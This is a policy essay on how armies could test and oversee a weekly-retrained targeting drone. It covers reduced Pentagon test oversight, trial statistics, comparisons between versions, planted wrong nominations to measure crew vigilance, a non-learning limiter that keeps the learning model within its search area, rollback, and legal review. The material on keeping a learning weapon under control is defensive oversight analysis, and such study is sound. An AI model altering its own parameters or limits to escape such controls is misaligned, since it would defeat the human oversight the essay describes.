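The manual came from the office of the DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test director. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth argued that the office's redundant work was slowing weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported a promised saving of $300 million a year. The Institute for Defense Analyses,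 a Pentagon-funded think tank that supported the office, then received notice that all its tasks for the office were ending, as CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, but there are now almost four programmes per civilian post, up from three.

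The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so testing continues, but the cuts weaken the outside check on whether a service has tested enough. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the auditors found the cuts were causing weapons to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

Outsiders can also see less of the test results. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing its reports on weapons testing (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Another Pentagon office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

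If ten of the 173 programmes retrained a model every week, they would produce 520 versions a year. An office with 45 civilian posts could not examine each one, so automatic tests would have to check most updates, with people looking only at the exceptions.

### Three thousand trials, 52 times a year

Suppose testers want to show that the drone nominates a marked ambulance less than once in every 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure would be 0.999 to the power *n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, testers need this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

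0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 3,000 trials if none fail. If one fails, testers need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The table applies the shortcut to a drone with weekly updates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials per version | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,600 |
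| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,560,000 |

Whether 156,000 is a large number depends on the kind of trial. A computer can score 3,000 recorded images in minutes, once somebody has collected and labelled them. But 3,000 live nominations would take 75 days at 40 a day, and the drone would have had ten more updates by then.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty video frames of the same ambulance are closer to one trial than to 30. If *k* frames show each vehicle and the results for those frames have a correlation of *r*, the number of trials that *n* frames are really worth is

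*n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With 30 frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames are worth only about 190 trials.

With weekly testing, the 95 per cent confidence applies to only one version at a time. If all 52 versions in a year fail once in 1,000 encounters, each still has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 93 per cent. The test also rejects many good versions. A version that fails only once in 10,000 encounters has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in the 3,000 test encounters, so an army would reject such a version in about 13 weeks of the year.

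Updating once a month would reduce trials to 36,000 a year and lessen both problems, but it would also leave known faults in the field longer.

### When older results still count

Testers do not have to start again every Monday if they can show what has stayed the same. Results for the drone's radio or its shutdown switch remain valid as long as nobody changes those parts or the way the model interacts with them. For the model itself, testers can run the old and new versions over the same images and count how often they disagree:

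new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases where the versions disagree

Suppose the old version passed its 3,000 trials, and the new version then gives the same answers as the old one on all of 30,000 fresh images from similar conditions. The old version's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the two versions probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such images, each with 95 per cent confidence. The new version's failure rate is therefore probably below 1.1 in 1,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Nobody has to label the 30,000 images, because the computer only compares the two versions' answers.

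Retraining is meant to change how the system behaves, so some disagreement between the old and new versions is normal. If they disagree on 600 of the 30,000 images, the formula no longer gives a useful limit, but analysts need to inspect only those 600. Suppose the new version is wrong on 250 of them and right on the other 350. Its overall error rate has fallen by 100 in 30,000, or about a third of a percentage point. Crews still need to hear about the 250 new mistakes. If any involve ambulances, the earlier ambulance trials no longer count and have to be repeated.

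Because small changes add up, testers should always compare a new version with the last fully tested one.

Test images also become less useful when engineers can see which ones a model fails on. Engineers tend to adjust the model until it passes, and its score then no longer predicts performance on new images. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that is expected to grow over time.

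Memory is harder to test. If the drone stores its operator's last 50 decisions, there are about a million billion possible sequences of approvals and vetoes, not counting the accompanying images. Testers can try only a sample, so their results hold only while the army keeps the memory within the range they tried. If a drone changes its own parameters during a mission, nobody has a chance to compare versions. Earlier results then apply only to parts that the learning cannot alter.

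Old test results can be reused only if someone keeps them. The Pentagon's test office has relied on a data repository managed by the Institute for Defense Analyses, and GAO asked whether the department needs its own.

### A list of changes that trigger retesting

Instead of leaving each programme to decide which changes matter, a rule could set a minimum list. It might look like this:

| Change | Minimum response |
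|---|---|
| New parameters | Automatic comparison with the last fully tested version |
| Larger memory, or new kinds of stored information | Tests with a range of realistic memories |
| New source of training labels | Check of a sample of labels, then a test with crews |
| New sensor, region or season | Fresh trials in those conditions |
| Another vendor's model | Full test |
| Total disagreement with the tested version above a set limit | Full test |

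The list would cover changes that a programme office might not regard as modifications, such as additions to a frozen model's memory. Comparing parameters and answers takes little time once engineers have automated it, but trials in a new region could take weeks.

The main objection to a long list is that it discourages small repairs. Engineers may leave a known fault alone if fixing it leads to a month of testing, even though the directive calls for unintended behaviour to be corrected quickly. A rule could allow an urgent fix after a short test and withdraw permission automatically if the full test has not followed within, say, 30 days.

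Task-based certification, one of the methods in the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, could also limit what a system loses approval to do after retraining. Testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as a pilot gains separate qualifications. If retraining damaged the drone's ability to recognise towed guns, the drone could lose its certificate for guns but continue to nominate tanks. This works only if testers can show that the damage is limited to guns, which is difficult when the model uses the same parameters to recognise all vehicle types.

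### Planted wrong nominations

None of these comparisons measures the operators. To do that, testers can mix nominations they know to be wrong into a crew's work and count how many the crew vetoes. How many they need depends on the size of the change they want to detect. For a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 per cent, the number for each version is

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 62

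Here 0.8 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning that it detects four out of five falls of this size. Smaller falls require far more planted nominations, about 690 per version for a fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

This test is practical for detecting large falls in the catch rate. Ten crews could each judge six or seven planted nominations a week. If one crew judged all 62 alongside a normal week's 280 real nominations, almost a fifth of what it saw would be planted. The crew would probably become more alert, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

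Airport security has used a similar method for years. X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. The risk is greater with a weapon system, because an operator who approves a planted target could start an attack rather than just a bag search. An army should therefore use recorded missions on a system with no connection to an armed drone.

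The absolute rate will probably look better in the test than in combat, because crews are more careful at a quiet desk. The difference between two versions should be more reliable, as long as crews judge both under the same conditions. Testers also have to take the planted mistakes from the current version's real errors, such as the 250 in the comparison above. If they plant only last year's errors with trailers, the test won't show how well crews catch this year's errors with fuel trucks.

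### Rules for using vetoes as training data

A rule could bar engineers from using an operator's approval or veto as a training label until someone else has established what the vehicle was. It should also cover how engineers choose between versions and what the system keeps in memory, because either can reintroduce the operators' mistakes. The rule would interrupt the loop in which retraining spreads errors that operators miss.

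The burden is mostly on analysts' time. At five minutes a case, checking a week's 280 nominations would take 23 hours. Teaching the model about a new decoy would also take longer.

A stronger objection is that if the drone does not learn from a veto, it may nominate the same fuel truck again an hour later, and a crew that vetoes it five times will reasonably conclude that its vetoes are being ignored. Engineers could handle this without retraining by adding the vehicle to a short list that suppresses repeat nominations and expires after a day. The list is a form of memory, but people can read, test and clear it.

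Independent analysts can also make mistakes, and they may make the same ones if they look at the same blurred video. A rule requiring a second source, such as another sensor or a later image, would be more useful than one requiring only a second person.

### A limiter that does not learn

The drone could carry separate software that does not learn and that enforces limits on its search area, flight time and number of engagements. The learning part would be unable to change this software, and the operator's stop command would also go through it. Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can step in and bring the system to a safe state.

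The method suits a learning weapon because the test results stay valid as the weapon learns. If 3,000 trials have shown that the limiter keeps the drone inside its area, testers can rely on that result for all 52 versions, provided that the limiter and its connections stay the same. The method is also the only one of the six provisions that acts quickly enough to stop a drone that has changed during a mission.

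A limiter can enforce only what engineers can write down as a fixed rule. It will stop a drone that leaves its assigned valley, but if the model classes a tractor inside the valley as a tank, the limiter can't catch the error because it has no better way to identify tanks.

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a more ambitious design that could help a little. A decision module checks whether the current image lies outside the range of the model's training data. If it does, the module hands control to a simpler, more dependable alternative, which for the drone might mean making no nomination. For a learning weapon, engineers should fix that range when testers approve the system. Otherwise the range will expand to include each unfamiliar vehicle the drone learns from, and the module will stop reacting to it.

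The extra software uses computing power, which is scarce on small drones, and testers have to verify that it switches in time and does not interact badly with the model. Defining the safe limits is also difficult. A drone that turns back whenever its model's confidence is low may be safe for civilians but useless to the soldiers it was supposed to protect.

### Monitoring and returning to an approved version

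Once a version is in the field, the army can monitor its performance and go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong. The Department of Defense manual already calls for alerts, timely detection of changes in the data, and the ability to return to earlier versions. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds that testers and users should set thresholds for intervening, and suggests fielding a system in stages.

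Monitoring works best for large, visible changes, such as a sudden doubling of nominations, and is slow to detect a rise in wrong approvals. In the earlier example, 10 of 910 approvals were wrong before retraining and 18 of 958 afterwards. To detect a difference of that size with 80 per cent power, experts would have to check about 3,800 approvals from each version, or roughly four months' worth, and no version lasts that long if the system is updated weekly. Testers can detect the underlying fall in the catch rate with 62 planted nominations, because they know in advance that every one is wrong.

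Going back to an old, approved version also has risks. The army may have retrained the model because snow had fallen or the enemy had new decoys, and the old version would handle them no better than before. Crews may also have forgotten its typical mistakes. Engineers should therefore keep testing the old version under current conditions, and remind crews of its weaknesses when they restore it.

Technicians would have to restore the drone's memory as well as its parameters. Suppose the drone has stored a week of mistaken approvals and they reload only the approved parameters. The drone could go on making much the same nominations, and the technicians might wrongly conclude that retraining was not the cause.

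### New certificates and legal reviews

A rule could require operators to earn a certificate by passing a short test after the briefing on a new version's errors. For 200 operators, a 20-minute briefing and test would take about 67 hours of working time. Repeating it weekly would take almost 3,500 hours a year, and operators would soon start clicking through it without paying attention, so the rule should apply only when the pattern of errors changes.

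Legal reviews could work similarly. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A 2006 ICRC guide extends this to weapons that states later modify. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive also calls for legal review of modifications. None of these texts gives a figure for how much a model must change to require another review.

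Lawyers could supply one by approving a range instead of a single version. They might accept the drone for named target types in open country, as long as it wrongly flags no more than 4 per cent of civilian vehicles. New versions within the range would need no new review. If a model's true rate of wrong flags were 3 per cent, testers would need about 2,200 civilian vehicles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below the limit. The 2,000 images in the example's regression test would not quite be enough, even if each showed a different civilian vehicle.

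Error rates rarely decide the basic verdict of a weapons review, because the reviewer asks whether the weapon can be used lawfully at all. A drone that flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles could still be lawful in a desert with no civilians. A repeated review is useful mainly because lawyers can attach conditions to it, such as keeping the June version away from towns. Commanders would then have a current limit to apply when they plan an attack.

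### How civilian regulators handle learning

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Under powers that Congress granted in 2022, the maker of a medical device can submit a change plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

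An army could write such a plan for the drone, listing the vehicle types and sensors, requiring verified labels and setting the largest permitted rise in errors over the approved version. This would answer the argument that a drone which learns as designed has not changed, because the design would have to include limits that someone outside the programme had approved.

The comparison is weaker in two ways. A hospital can often learn from a biopsy whether a scan was read correctly, but an army may never learn what a vetoed vehicle was. The agency is also independent of the companies it regulates, while an army would often be approving its own plan.

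The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but one of its rules addresses the kind of risk that the drone's log of approvals and vetoes creates. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it enters service, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The phrase "as far as possible" gives developers wide discretion. Under the Act, changes that developers describe in advance also do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment.

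Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The 2024 guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency covers models that developers freeze before approval, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI. Regulators with long experience of safety-critical software have not yet approved a method for "learning" AI, which is a good reason for armies to go slowly as well.

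US aviation rules also set a useful default by treating any change to an aircraft as major unless it has no appreciable effect on matters such as strength, reliability or operating characteristics. A similar rule for weapons would require a programme office to show that a retrained model was still much the same, whereas under the directive somebody has to show that it "substantially" differs.

### What existing rules can carry

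The Pentagon could introduce parts of all six provisions without a new directive. The table lists the text it could rely on and what would still be missing.

| Provision | Existing American text | What new text would add |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting triggers | The manual requires criteria for tests after fielding | A minimum list that includes memory and accumulated change |
| Planted nominations | The manual covers users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | A duty to measure the catch rate again after updates |
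| Vetoes as training data | The manual requires a strategy against harmful effects of operational data | A ban on using unchecked decisions as labels |
| Fixed limiter | The directive requires engagements within intended limits and a means of deactivation | A duty to keep both outside the learning part |
| Monitoring and return | The manual covers alerts and earlier versions | Thresholds, and copies of the memory as well as the model |
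| Certificates and legal review | The directive requires periodic training reviews and legal review of modifications | A link between both and the test results |

Retesting triggers, planted nominations, and monitoring with a way to revert are the easiest measures to read into the existing rules. A programme manager could put all three into the next test plan and cite the manual in support. The rules on vetoes and a separate limiter need new wording, because an army can comply with the present texts without adopting either. Making certificates expire when a model's errors change would also require new wording.

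NATO could include the same provisions in its certification standard, since its reliability principle already calls for testing throughout a system's life. The UN text's clause on mission parameters gives states a reason to adopt the limiter, the most direct way to prevent a weapon from extending its own search area. The UN provisions on legal reviews could support approving a range of versions. But neither organisation can compel a state to carry out the tests or publish them.

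The manual's exclusions would remain a problem even if the Pentagon adopted everything in the table. Good methods for testing reinforcement learning and generative AI may take years to develop, but a programme can record without them how often it trains a language model, where the labels come from and which version was running on a given day. The Pentagon could apply the manual's record-keeping duties to the excluded systems now and add the performance tests when it has them.
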